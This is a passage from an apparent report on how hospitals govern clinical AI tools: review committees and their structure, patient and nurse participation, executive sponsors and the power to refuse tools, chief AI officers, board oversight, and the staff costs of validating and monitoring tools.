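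The committee should also limit its approval to the setting it examined. Approval of an AI scribe for outpatient clinics, for example, doesn't address two problems that arise with inpatients. In intensive care, consultants and relatives come and go during conversations, and clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* stressed that everyone present should know about the scribe. On ordinary wards, a junior doctor pointed out in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, some patients have dementia or delirium and can't give consent.

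Even a good consent policy depends on what clinicians do during the consultation. In the survey of British GPs, 37 percent of those using an AI scribe did not routinely ask patients for consent, though the respondents were a convenience sample, so the true share could be quite different. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* wanted a standard consent process, so that the burden would not fall on each of them at every visit. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, found that organisations' approval rules often fail to specify the support clinicians need during the consultation. A committee could fix much of this by adding a sentence about the scribe to the appointment letter and a consent tick box to the record, then checking how often staff use the box.

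### Separate or merged, central or federated

Health systems organise this expertise differently. Parker and colleagues found that some review AI tools in a fully separate process, some have added AI to their existing software oversight, and some use a hybrid in which existing offices do part of the review.

Members of a separate AI committee who review tools every month learn to recognise a weak validation study, and nobody can approve an AI tool as ordinary software. However, the reviews can overlap. The same AI scribe may have to pass purchasing, security and privacy reviews before the AI committee asks similar questions about it. A separate committee is also easier to abolish, because no other hospital business depends on it.

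Merged review avoids both problems, and it makes more sense as AI spreads. HealthLeaders quotes Schwamm, who leads a committee at one US health system, as saying that about 15 percent of its digital health applications openly used AI and that the share could reach 60 percent within a year. The system therefore kept one process for digital tools and added an AI advisory committee to it instead of creating two parallel structures, which is close to the hybrid model. Intermountain went further and wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, with mixed teams to review tools in each area.

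When hospitals merge AI review with software review, experienced software reviewers may not know what to ask about AI. They are used to programs that behave the same way from year to year, so they may not think to check for drift. Parker and colleagues found that systems with merged review trained their reviewers and sometimes needed to add one with technical knowledge of AI. Merged review seems the most likely to last, because hospitals will always need to oversee their software. But reviewers could gradually stop asking the questions specific to AI unless someone is responsible for raising them.

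A health system with several hospitals must also decide whether to review AI tools centrally or at each hospital. Central review produces consistent decisions and makes good use of a few experts. Of the 36 institutions in Idnay and colleagues' study, 22 made decisions about generative AI from the top down. But a central team may know little about a distant hospital's patients, and the accuracy of a sepsis model can vary widely between hospitals. Under federated review, each hospital does its own assessment. Its staff know the local workflow, but they may repeat work already done elsewhere, and do it less well.

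Some large systems split the work by subject, handling legal and privacy review centrally and leaving each site to assess performance and clinical fit. This is sensible because sites have different patients but are likely to share the same vendor contract. Others centralise only the register of tools, or review system-wide software centrally and leave specialist tools to departments. Sites need to share their results in all these arrangements, and many of the larger systems told Parker and colleagues that they were still working on this.

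Committees also differ in their powers. Some only advise the person whose budget will pay for the tool, while others make the decision or make recommendations to senior executives. An advisory committee leaves the decision with the person who will run the service and suits experts who have no management role, but a determined department head can ignore it. In some systems, decision-makers who want a tool despite the committee's objections can ask the committee how to reduce the risks. A committee with the power to decide is harder to ignore, but the department may feel less responsible for a tool that somebody else approved.

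Joyce and colleagues add that, if possible, the people who install a tool should not also oversee its installation. For example, a doctor who has spent six months persuading colleagues to try an AI scribe would find it hard to report that it doesn't work.

Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues spoke to had governance teams of only one to three people. Such a team can make a decision the same day, and its members know every tool in the building, but it can't cover every discipline and is vulnerable to a single resignation. Some of these teams concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, IT integration, privacy and legal compliance, and judged local performance through informal pilots or reviews after launch. A team like that would probably have accepted Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model.

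A small hospital would probably do best to merge AI review into an existing quality or IT committee and keep it centralised. Two or three people could do the routine work and call in a lawyer, an ethicist or a data scientist when needed. The hospital might share those specialists with a larger hospital nearby. Parker and colleagues found that smaller systems generally centralised their reviews, and that systems with less money were more likely to train existing staff.

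North Country Hospital instead set up a separate committee. The hospital has no chief AI officer, innovation team or data science department, and Batchelder and Dale argue that without a common forum its departments would each have made their own decisions. To save time, the committee fast-tracks administrative tools that play no part in patient care. Its members come from clinical care, IT, informatics, operations, compliance and ethics, but none is described as a data scientist. The committee asks vendors to complete a questionnaire on validation, bias testing and drift, so it depends on vendors for answers that a larger hospital could check. The account is a sponsored article by the committee's co-chair and the founder of the sponsoring consultancy, so it probably shows the committee at its best.

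### How a Canadian hospital system built its committee

Most published accounts describe existing committees. The Canadian case Kim and colleagues published in 2025 is more useful to a hospital starting out because it shows how staff interviews led to a particular structure.

The interviews showed that the hospital system already used several AI tools but had no common way of overseeing them. Only some teams assessed whether a tool was feasible or involved clinicians in choosing it. Monitoring and documentation were often missing. No one provided ethical oversight of AI in clinical practice.

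The researchers sorted these findings under the four headings of their framework: People, Process, Technology and Operations. The system had something to build on under the first three, such as its data infrastructure, but almost nothing under Operations, which covers the budget, training, documentation and measures of success that keep a process running. The researchers then held workshops where staff adapted the framework to their organisation.

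Under People, the participants chose to put the AI committee inside the existing digital health structure. They wanted members from different fields, all with basic technical knowledge, and asked for written expectations and a yearly review of membership. Under Process, they supported a central inventory and one standard procedure with more scrutiny for riskier tools. They also decided that the committee would oversee AI, while department heads would keep deciding which tools to adopt.

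The system adopted the resulting policies and created the committee as a subcommittee of its digital health committee, with clinical, technical, ethics, research and patient members. The subcommittee then began testing its policies on different uses of AI and revising them. The initial requirements were deliberately simple so that the system could add to them later.

In Parker and colleagues' terms, this is a merged, central and advisory committee. The yearly membership review, though small, could matter a great deal for durability, because it gives the system a regular chance to notice missing expertise, such as when its only ethicist has left. The committee's weak point is its advisory role, because it will have to rely on somebody more senior to intervene if a department head adopts a tool over its objections. The participants also remained worried about long-term costs and about who would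 own the technology, problems that choosing the right members doesn't solve.

### Who is missing

Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 34 of the 36 institutions that Idnay and colleagues surveyed. Nurses, patients and community representatives took part far less often. Eight institutions had no formal committee or weren't sure whether they had one, and none of these involved patients or community representatives. The respondents were leaders, and 15 of them answered only for a research centre and not for its affiliated hospital, so the survey may have missed some nurses who took part.

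Cary and colleagues attribute the absence of nurses from committees to a lack of training in AI and to the way hospitals organise nurses' time. A doctor in an informatics post may have committee work in the job description, while a ward nurse usually needs somebody to cover the shift. Cary and colleagues recommend protected time for nurse leaders to serve on committees. They acknowledge that few studies have compared tools designed with and without nurses, so the size of the benefit from involving nurses is unknown.

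Ethics expertise is more common but patchy. An ethicist took part in decisions at 13 of the institutions Idnay and colleagues surveyed, and an ethics committee did at another ten. Seven had neither. At the remaining six, the senior leader who responded didn't know, so any ethicist involved there probably isn't changing many decisions.

*Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* shows how a subject can be neglected when it has no secure place in the governance process. It apparently draws on the same interviews from which Nong and colleagues identified three types of governance. The researchers left their questions about equity until the end to see whether anyone would raise the subject unprompted. Interviewees from nine of the 13 centres mentioned equity or bias at some point, but only four centres treated either as a priority in governing AI. Most interviewees thought of equity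 as a property of the model, such as equal accuracy across racial groups. Fewer asked what the hospital would do to patients based on the model's output, as the team with the missed-appointments model had.

Where centres did prioritise equity, it was generally because of one person's interest or dedication, which is a poor foundation for a lasting programme. One centre instead required its data scientists to work through a long list of questions about each model, including whether an input such as postcode was standing in for race, and whether a difference in performance reflected a real difference in health or unequal care. This is a better arrangement because a new employee can use the list from the first day.

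The study's interviewees were mainly informatics and data leaders, so a nurse or ethicist at the same centre might have given a different account.

Patients are the hardest group to include. Many of the health systems Parker and colleagues spoke to wanted a patient's view but reported legal and logistical difficulties in letting people who weren't employees see the full review. Review files can contain a vendor's confidential documents or details of security weaknesses. The health systems also found it hard to recruit patients with relevant knowledge or to train others well enough to take part.

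Some systems bring in ethics professionals who know the research on patients' opinions. This is quick and raises no confidentiality problem, but an ethicist can only report what patients have said about other tools in other places. Other systems consult an existing patient committee, which may be hard to use. In *Advancing clinician–patient communication in academic hospitals*, a study unrelated to AI, most survey respondents said their hospital had a patient and family advisory council, but hospital doctors had little access to the councils and found working with them an administrative burden. A member of one council said the hospital had recently shrunk it to save money.

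Stanford Health Care has worked around some of these obstacles by training a panel of patients in the basics of AI and paying them for their time. It recruited the panel in autumn 2024, with 14 members according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) and ten according to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*. Some members had long careers in computer science, and others were new to AI.

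For each review, the ethics team writes the patient panel a plain description of what the tool does, why its proposers want it, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff. Four panel members then discuss it on a video call with a moderator. The ethicists combine the members' comments with the views of clinicians and developers in a draft report, and the whole panel can suggest changes before it goes to the health system's leaders. Because the patients work from the plain description, they may never need to see the confidential file.

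Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* that, after a year, patients had given useful advice without delaying the assessments. Patients with long experience of the hospital could point out problems in the clinical workflows where staff were introducing AI. This is encouraging, but the report comes from people who ran the panel or served on it as patient representatives. They also describe patients as largely excluded from AI governance elsewhere in the United States, so few hospitals could provide a comparison. The project had outside research funding, and a hospital without a grant would have to pay for a panel itself.

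A panel can also give good advice that nobody uses. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* argues that patients' comments need a defined route to decision-makers, through a part of the organisation that must receive them and act. At Stanford, the ethics team's report provides that route. Research on patients in other kinds of hospital governance supports this argument. According to *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, patients' influence depends on a clear role, access to information and real decision-making authority, among other conditions. A hospital meets none of these conditions if it gives one patient a seat among 20 professionals and sends that patient a technical file two days before the meeting.

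### Does a broader committee decide better?

No published study seems to have compared broad and narrow AI committees on the quality or speed of their decisions. Committee members tend to think that breadth helps. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, members of Tanzanian research ethics committees said that a mix of professions strengthened their reviews, including reviews of AI research. They had good reason to think so, but their opinion is limited evidence because people rarely describe their own committee as too large.

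CommonSpirit's committee is some evidence that a large group can say no. Besides dropping the scribe vendor, its 25 members had rejected 17 proposed uses of AI by July 2026, when the system had 260 AI tools in use. A committee of five might have rejected the same 17, but it might also have approved a contract that only a privacy specialist would have read in full.

There is equally little evidence on whether larger committees decide more slowly. Nine respondents to Idnay and colleagues' survey added comments, and slow decision-making was among the problems they raised, but the survey didn't link it to the number of people involved. Intermountain's mixed teams aim to decide within 30 days, but AHA does not report how often they meet that target. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* attributes much of the difficulty of mixed teams to competing priorities and departments that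 make decisions separately, and both problems can occur with a committee of any size.

The number of people who must approve a tool may matter more than the number who can comment on it. Suppose each reviewer works independently and has a 90 percent chance of finishing within two weeks. If three of them must sign off, the chance that all three finish in time is 73 percent. With ten it is 35 percent, and with 25 it is 7 percent. Most of these people have other jobs, so 90 percent may be too high. A hospital with dozens of tools waiting would soon have a backlog.

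A hospital can get most of the benefit of broad expertise without having every committee member approve every proposal. A small core group could review each proposal and bring in other members when a tool involves their field. The privacy officer and the ethicist would review an AI scribe, for example, but not software that predicts linen orders. The core group might miss questions outside its training, as a group of data scientists might have done with the missed-appointments model. A short intake form with a question about who could be worse off if the tool works as planned would catch some of those cases.

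Hospitals could also collect the missing evidence themselves. For each review, a coordinator would record how long each member took and who raised any point that changed the outcome. After 50 reviews, the committee would know which members regularly cause delays and which find problems that others miss. It should be cautious about removing members based on this record, because a lawyer who changes only one decision in 50 may have prevented the most expensive mistake of the year.

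## Executive sponsorship and the authority to refuse a tool

A governance committee needs a senior executive to enforce its refusals, because even an expert committee can lose an argument with a department head who has already promised staff a new tool. HIMSS, a health technology association, advises health systems to have an executive sponsor whose authority crosses departments, supported by a governance council. *To implement health AI, first decide who’s accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes eight steps that the American Medical Association (AMA) recommends for building a programme, starting with executive accountability. Both are expert advice, and neither compares programmes with and without a sponsor.

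### The sponsor, the chair, the champion and the chief AI officer

The sponsor is easily confused with other people who work on AI. The committee chair runs the meetings and gets reviews finished. A clinical champion wants a particular tool and persuades colleagues to use it. Parker and colleagues found that some governance teams get their information about a tool from its champion, which is convenient but makes an advocate the source of the evidence. A chief AI officer may be the sponsor, work for the sponsor or have little to do with governance.

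Suppose an ambient scribe makes too many errors during its trial when patients speak through an interpreter. The champion, whose clinic has started finishing on time, asks for an exception. The committee, led by its chair, refuses, and the head of outpatient services appeals to the chief operating officer. The programme then needs its sponsor, who has the rank to defend the decision to another executive, because a chair who works two levels below the chief operating officer probably doesn't.

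One person can hold several of these roles. HealthLeaders reports that the committee Schwamm chairs includes the health system's chief information officer (CIO) and other senior leaders, and that it can advance a tool, send it back or decline it. Because these executives are members, the committee hardly needs a separate route to senior management, but a junior data scientist may hesitate to criticise a tool that the CIO likes.

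### Choosing tools and judging them

AI strategy concerns which tools a hospital should seek, given its mission, money and staff, while AI governance concerns whether a particular tool is fit to use on its patients. For example, whether to spend money on reducing doctors' evening paperwork is a strategic question, but whether a particular AI scribe makes too many errors is a question for governance. A hospital may reject an accurate tool because it has more urgent problems, or badly want a tool that turns out to be unsafe.

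Parker and colleagues recommend that executives set the AI strategy, and say the governance system should not have to write or update it. Strategy and governance still affect each other. A hospital with clear priorities sends its committee fewer tools to review, and they say that any AI strategy should make setting up governance a priority.

Many health systems nevertheless give both jobs to one leader or group. Sutter Health's staff profile *Ashley Beecy, MD* describes a chief AI officer who leads strategy, governance and deployment. When VCU Health in Virginia was recruiting a chief data and AI officer, the job covered both AI adoption and its safe and ethical use, according to VCU Health's *Health system leaders split on this new C-suite role*. At Providence, a large health system, a Generative AI Leadership Council both oversees responsible use and advances the strategy, HealthLeaders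 reports. Separate groups led by the chief data officer, the chief information security officer and the chief ethicist feed into that council, so at least some of the checking starts outside it.

The conflict of interest is clearest when the executive has a target to meet. Suppose a chief AI officer's bonus depends on putting 20 tools into use this year. By November, nineteen are in use, and the twentieth is the scribe with the interpreter problem. The officer would lose the bonus by refusing it, but would lose nothing by approving it with a promise to fix the errors later, until a patient was harmed. This can affect even an honest officer, because validation results are often ambiguous and someone who needs the tool approved will tend to read them favourably.

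A hospital may have good reasons to combine the roles. Sanford Health, a largely rural system, has created the post of chief transformation officer, which gives its chief executive and board "a single point of accountability" for how the system evaluates, governs and scales technology, according to AHA's *The C-Suite Rewrites the Org Chart* (2026). When two executives share the work, each can blame the other for a tool that fails. A small hospital may not have a second executive with time for AI.

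But a hospital can make one person accountable for AI and still let someone else stop a tool. One executive could lead both AI strategy and governance if the chief medical officer could veto a clinical tool on safety grounds and only the chief executive could overrule that veto, in writing. The executive leading AI would still answer for the results, but would no longer be the only judge of the tools he or she had chosen.

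### Who leads decisions at 36 research centres

Idnay and colleagues' survey of generative AI decisions provides the best available count of executive involvement. They invited 64 US clinical research centres in July and August 2024, and 36 responded. Senior leaders took part in decisions at 94.4 percent of these centres, far more often than nurses or patients, and 77.8 percent had a formal committee or task force.

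Respondents could name more than one group as leading the decisions. Cross-functional committees were named at 29 centres and clinical leaders at 18, so at least 11 centres named both. Centres without a formal committee relied more on clinical leaders.

Taking part in decisions is much weaker than sponsoring oversight, and an executive's involvement evidently doesn't guarantee that anybody checks the tools. Seven centres said they had not evaluated their deployed language models. Only two centres lacked senior involvement, so at least five had senior leaders taking part in decisions but had done no evaluations. Some of these centres may have had nothing in routine use, because 27 of the 36 surveyed were still experimenting and the survey did not separate live systems from those in development.

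The survey also can't show whether sponsorship helps a programme last, because only two centres lacked senior involvement, too few for a useful comparison.

### CommonSpirit's committee

*What's Holding AI Back?* (Wicklund, 2025) reports that by October 2025, a proposed AI project at CommonSpirit Health went through three levels of review: first data management and patient advisory councils, then the data and AI governance committee, and finally an IT executive steering committee. The governance committee, which met every two weeks, issued most or all of the refusals.

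According to this account, a project needs approval from both the committee and the executives, but the committee can stop it on its own. This gives the committee strong authority if its refusals are final, but it is unclear whether the executives can revive a project that the committee has rejected.

The committee has refused things that mattered. It dropped the scribe vendor over patient data, which was probably harder than turning away a new vendor because it ended an existing relationship. Daniel Barchi, the CIO, told Wicklund that other refusals concerned doubtful clinical benefit or algorithmic bias. Anita Ho, one of the system's ethicists, has also described "a complete stop" to the development of some tools and to some vendor negotiations, in Catholic Health World's *CommonSpirit reviews clinical, ethical aspects in data and AI decision-making* (2025). Her account is useful because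 she works outside the IT department, though she is still an insider.

Refusals are rare, however. Barchi counted 15 in October 2025, when about 200 tools were in use. AHA's July 2026 totals were 17 refusals and 260 tools. If no tools left service in between, the committee approved about 60 and refused two over that period. The low rate could mean that the earlier councils filter out weak proposals, that departments have learned what the committee will accept, or that the committee has become less strict. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many proposals departments changed or withdrew during review, and how the approved tools performed afterwards.

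In *AI at CommonSpirit*, from Becker's Hospital Review, Barchi sees the refusals as proof of "a viable and good safety system", but they don't prove that the committee rejects the right tools.

In the same interview, Barchi estimated that AI and other automation save CommonSpirit more than $100 million a year. CommonSpirit's governance dashboard displays the number 120, which, according to AHA, is how many people died in North American hospital car parks and garages the previous year. It is there to remind leaders that AI is one risk among many. That is a fair point, but it favours adoption, and the dashboard is meant for oversight. Because Barchi speaks publicly for both the benefits of AI and the system that restrains it, a committee with ethicists, lawyers and nurses is even more important.

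### Intermountain's board committees

Intermountain Health started at the top, with its board, by adding AI to the charter of every existing board committee. Dozens of projects enter the review process each month, and riskier ones move up, in some cases to the board for approval, according to *Intermountain turns AI into a tailwind* in Becker's Hospital Review. Dan Liljenquist, the chief strategy officer, said about 300 AI projects were under way.

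Like other forms of merged review, this arrangement should be hard to abolish. It also brings AI before directors already responsible for related matters.

The mixed teams below the board that review tools also set priorities, look for risks, handle legal and compliance questions, approve tools and put them into practice. These duties can conflict, because a team that has made a tool its top priority may find it awkward to reject that tool later. Board approval is a check on this for the riskiest tools, but only if the team rates the risk honestly.

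Spreading responsibility across committees can also mean that nobody weighs a tool as a whole. An ambient scribe might save money, introduce errors into notes and send recordings to a vendor. If a different board committee reviewed each of these effects, each could find its own part tolerable even if the combination was not. Intermountain would need to say which committee makes the final decision on such a tool. A tool that needs approval from a committee that meets quarterly could also easily miss the teams' 30-day target.

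The two cases show that a health system can give the power to refuse a tool to a specialist committee or build it into the board's ordinary work. They do not show which arrangement is better, because AHA gives no count of refusals for Intermountain and the accounts of both systems come mostly from their own executives.

### Does a programme need a sponsor to survive?

The usual argument for sponsorship runs roughly like this:

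1. A review changes what a hospital does only if the reviewers have authority.
2. In a hospital, authority comes from executives.
3. A programme without an executive sponsor will therefore be ignored.

A review needs authority behind it. A committee can write an excellent report on a sepsis alert's false alarms, but if the head of the emergency department is free to ignore it, the alert will keep running unchanged. Parker and colleagues say that governance bodies must have the power to assess tools and that decision-makers need to take their recommendations seriously. Persuasion can also work, especially where colleagues trust the reviewers, but it is least reliable when a powerful department badly wants the tool.

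Much of a committee's authority to refuse a tool comes from executives, because they control budgets and settle disputes between departments. But a hospital board outranks its executives and can give a committee power directly. A routine rule can also give the committee power over purchases, even when no executive is paying attention, if it bars the purchasing office from signing a contract for an AI tool without the committee's approval. Upgrades can bypass purchasing, so IT staff need a matching rule for switching on new AI functions.

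So the conclusion is too strong. A programme needs somebody who can enforce its decisions, and an executive sponsor is the most obvious candidate, particularly in the early years before rules and habits exist. *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach*, a recent study of adoption rather than oversight, is consistent with this view. It concludes that leadership is an "operational catalyst" that helps organisations use good data and technology, not an upstream cause.

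Suppose the chief medical officer who sponsored a programme retires, and the successor has other priorities. The next time a department head appeals against a refusal, nobody senior defends the committee's decision. Other departments hear about this and stop bringing their tools to the committee, though it may still meet.

In a late 2024 survey of chief executives at 1,059 US hospitals and health systems, 40 percent had no formal succession plan for the chief executive, down from 55 percent in 2014 (AHA, 2026). The survey did not cover AI sponsors, but a hospital without a succession plan for its chief executive is unlikely to have one for the person who oversees its algorithms.

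Before joining Sutter, Beecy founded AI governance at NewYork-Presbyterian. Researchers could learn more about dependence on individuals by comparing that programme's reviews, live checks and refusals before and after the move than by running another survey of current sponsors. In the meantime, a hospital can cheaply reduce its dependence on one person by attaching sponsorship to a post, naming a deputy, and briefing each new sponsor on past refusals and the reasons for them.

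**When the sponsor gains from adoption.** A sponsor who stays can also do harm. An executive who has promised savings from AI may fund the committee generously, praise it in public and press it to approve whatever is in the plan. The committee would still look well supported in any survey about sponsorship. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold*, reports that senior doctors, nurses and clinical informatics leaders at major health systems think AI investment is outrunning strategic discipline. Their view suggests that the pressure to adopt is strong, though it doesn't show that executives are overriding safety reviews.

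Pressure from chief executives may grow. Manatt's *Making AI Work for Us*, a consultancy paper based on interviews with the chief executives of eleven health systems, argues that only strategies driven by the chief executive can deliver the promised benefits of AI. That may be true of strategy, but if the chief executive also has the final say on appeals over rejected tools, the committee needs a way to take a serious safety concern to the board.

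Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* gives its AI committee the job of governing and supporting AI tools in clinical systems and hospital operations. A written charter can outlast any sponsor. A new executive who wants to bypass the committee has to break or rewrite a published rule, and colleagues may notice.

However, a charter protects only the powers it spells out. If it says only that the committee "supports responsible use", a department can ignore a refusal without breaking any rule. A more useful charter would state which tools the committee must review, whether it can refuse them, and who may overrule it. The people who issued the charter can also amend it, so a board's charter is probably safer than one that depends on a single executive. The programme still needs separate funding for the data scientist who runs the checks.

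### Chief AI officers and the people they report to

Some health systems have responded to these problems by creating a senior job for AI, but there are few reliable figures on how many. Zachary Durst, of the executive search firm WittKieffer, said in Healthcare Innovation's *WittKieffer Execs on How the Chief AI Officer Role Is Evolving* that the firm had found six chief AI officers in the United States a few years earlier. Durst thought the number had more than quadrupled by May 2026, which would mean at least 25, but the firm had not recounted. WittKieffer recruits senior technology leaders for hospitals, so it has some interest in the job's success.

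There is no more agreement on what these officers should do than on how many there are. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, gives the officer the governance work of vetting new models, monitoring their performance and phasing out those that do badly. Hussein and colleagues suggest that an executive could develop the organisation's AI strategy and coordinate with governance committees, but note that none of the frameworks in their review formally describes the role. Two hospitals could therefore each report having a chief AI officer when one officer's job is to vet AI tools and the other's is to promote them.

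Who a chief AI officer reports to affects how free they are to refuse a tool. Durst said that these officers most often report through the CIO, with a strong tie to the chief medical information officer, a doctor who oversees clinical software. The CIO understands the record system and can get a tool switched off quickly. But a CIO under pressure to roll out AI would also be the boss of the person expected to object. The tie to the chief medical information officer helps only if that doctor can take an objection further.

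No published study seems to have compared how long oversight lasts in hospitals with and without a chief AI officer, or under officers with different reporting lines. Opinions are divided on whether health systems need the post. AMA's *Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?* reports that an entire panel at a health technology conference said they did not. VCU Health's CIO took the opposite view, saying that analytics and AI strategy could not be an "other duty as assigned" for leaders with full-time jobs. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Who will lead hospitals into the age of AI?*, a doctor at a community health system called for a chief AI officer who understands health care, while another warned that smaller systems might never be able to afford specialist roles.

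The post of chief AI officer may not last. Durst pointed out that many health systems had chief innovation officers 15 years ago, and that the job later became that of chief digital officer. AI governance may already be moving into the CIO's job, since *What health systems are adding to the CIO's job* (Diaz, 2026) lists it among the duties that health systems now give their CIOs. A programme that draws all its authority from a chief AI officer could lose it in a reorganisation, so its rules should specify which post inherits the power to refuse a tool.

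### What the board needs to see

The board is the one body that can check a sponsor who is too keen on adoption. Under the Joint Commission's guidance on AI, a hospital's governing body should receive periodic updates on AI use, outcomes and potential adverse events, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Manatt's *AI Governance Starts in the Boardroom* advises boards to fit AI into their existing oversight of quality, compliance and risk, and to agree with managers on which problems should come to the board. Directors would then oversee the programme without running it.

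Boards may struggle with this at first. *Board-level AI literacy as a missing governance capability*, a pilot study of boards and executives, found that board members knew little about AI and rarely received reports on it. It also found a correlation of 0.85 between executives' competence in AI and the extent to which their organisation had a vision for it, and interpreted this as a sign that executives drive the change. However, the reported significance level implies a sample of only about ten, and a correlation can't show which factor led to the other. The study is too small to establish what hospital boards know about AI, though it gives a reason to investigate.

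Directors can ask useful questions about a model without understanding how it works. In AHA's survey, 91 percent of respondents said their boards used measures of clinical quality, and 89 percent said their boards used measures of patient safety. A board could add a page on AI to its reports on these measures. The page would list the tools the committee refused, any refusals an executive overturned, and live tools whose checks are overdue. If it showed 60 approvals in a year and no refusals, a director could ask the committee chair, without the sponsor in the room, when the committee last wanted to refuse a tool.

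## What oversight costs and who pays for it

Even a committee with firm authority needs people to read vendors' documents, test tools and recheck them after launch. Many of these people do this work alongside other jobs, so a hospital can run a programme for years without knowing what it costs. Most of the cost recurs. For example, after paying for the initial review of a sepsis alert, a hospital pays to monitor it every year for as long as it is in use.

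### What the money pays for

| Cost | What it covers | When the hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Reading documents, checking privacy, security and law, committee time | Once per request, including requests it refuses |
| Local validation | Extracting data, finding out which patients had the condition, analysis | Once per tool, and again after a major update |
| Monitoring | Software that tracks performance, and staff to investigate what it finds | Every year for each live tool |
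| Training | Teaching clinicians to use a tool and reviewers to assess one | At launch and as staff change |
| Audits | Deeper checks of accuracy and fairness, and any certification fees | On a schedule, more often for riskier tools |

In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) expect that hospitals would need substantial new investment to follow the guidance that the Joint Commission issued with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of clinicians and companies. They suggest that continuous monitoring is among the most expensive parts. Their paper is a legal commentary without cost data, but people who run these tools have found the same.

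At a July 2026 meeting of about 50 people in Los Angeles, including health system executives, one leader described radiology triage tools, which move urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list, according to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026). The tools worked, but the business case that got each one approved had left out the training doctors needed, the new governance and compliance arrangements, and the legal risk of each missed notification.

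### What one review costs

The most detailed published figures come from Stanford. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models, one from Epic and one built at Stanford. Both predict whether a patient will die within a year, so that doctors can talk to the patient in time about the care they want. The audit took 145 person-hours in primary care, 88 on the cancer wards and 111 in general hospital medicine, an average of 115. It was spread over eight to ten months, mostly because people had to fit it around other work.

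Analysing the data took the most time, 48 hours on average. To find out which patients really were at high risk without waiting a year or more to see who died, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. In the two settings where the team had to send out requests for these answers, sending the requests took about 24 hours per setting. Organising a reward of chocolates took another 24 hours. The doctors needed only about seven hours to answer.

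About 40 of the 115 hours went on writing and rewriting code and slides, so Lu and colleagues estimated that repeating the work would take 75 hours. A hospital saves this time only if it keeps the code and somebody who understands it.

The audit found problems that the hospital would otherwise have missed. On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged 27 percent of the patients whom doctors judged to be at high risk, while Stanford's flagged 89 percent. Part of this gap came from the alert thresholds, which led Epic's model to flag far fewer patients overall. Doctors could also see the Stanford model's flag when they judged a patient's risk, which favoured that model. But Epic's model did especially badly for Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other", flagging only two of the 22 whom doctors judged to be at high risk.

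An audit like this covers only accuracy and fairness. Stanford also has a broader assessment, which *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes in three stages. Reviewers first ask whether the tool is worth having, using a simulation of its benefits, a financial projection and interviews about ethics. Next they work out how to install it and who will own it, including a budget owner responsible for financial decisions. Finally, they plan how to monitor it and measure its effects.

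The team had enough staff to finish one stage a month, with two under way at any time, so each stage took about two months. At twelve stages a year, the team could take about four tools through all three stages, which fit its goal of seeing three to five into use. A hospital with 40 requests a year would need ten times that capacity to review every tool this way. Stanford makes exceptions, and the team did only the ethics part before a pilot of a generative tool that drafted replies to patients' messages.

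The financial projections show why oversight can't depend on each tool covering its own costs. Of the first six tools the team assessed, three looked able to support themselves and three, including a model for hospital-acquired sepsis, needed outside money. Stanford's leaders advanced a screening tool for blocked leg arteries and a tool that improves documentation and billing codes, both of which were expected to support themselves. Stanford doesn't require every tool to do so, but a poorer hospital might have to, and it would then tend to choose tools that bring in revenue.

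Dollar estimates are much rougher. Callahan and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to integrate one AI model into clinical work. Glenn Cohen, a lawyer who co-wrote the commentary on the Joint Commission's guidance, gave a higher figure in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). People at major hospital systems had told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. He did not break that figure down.

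These sums seem too high for 115 hours of work. Boussina (2024) cites an estimate that reporting on the quality of care costs one US hospital more than $5 million and takes 100,000 person-hours, or about $50 an hour. At that rate, the staff time for Stanford's audit would cost about $6,000, and at three times the rate about $17,000. The larger figures presumably include software, integration with the record system and changes to clinical work, which a hospital would have to pay for even if it did no oversight. A finance director who is told that governance costs half a million dollars a tool should ask which of these costs the figure includes.

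Duke University Health System doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for its programme. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists two co-chairs, the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer for the health system's technology arm. If their salaries come from those posts, the cost of their hours on AI oversight won't appear in any AI budget.

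### Why the cost grows

A simple formula gives the staff time a programme needs:

Yearly hours = (requests × hours per review) + (live tools × hours of monitoring per tool)

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital receives 40 requests a year and spends 30 hours reviewing each one. It also has 100 live tools and spends 12 hours a year monitoring each one. Reviews and monitoring each take 1,200 hours, so the programme needs 2,400 hours a year. If the hospital approves all 40 requests every year and retires nothing, that annual total doubles in five years.

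| | Live tools | Review hours | Monitoring hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| After one year | 140 | 1,200 | 1,680 | 2,880 |
| After three years | 220 | 1,200 | 2,640 | 3,840 |
| After five years | 300 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 4,800 |

If a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, the programme now needs 2.7 people instead of 1.3, although requests have not increased. At $50 an hour, the yearly cost rises from $120,000 to $240,000, excluding software.

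Now suppose the budget stays at 2,400 hours. Reviews will probably still get 1,200, because a department is waiting for each answer and will complain about delays. That leaves 1,200 hours to monitor 300 tools, or four hours each instead of 12. The committee would be as busy as before and its backlog would not have grown, so nobody would have an obvious reason to notice the cut in monitoring.

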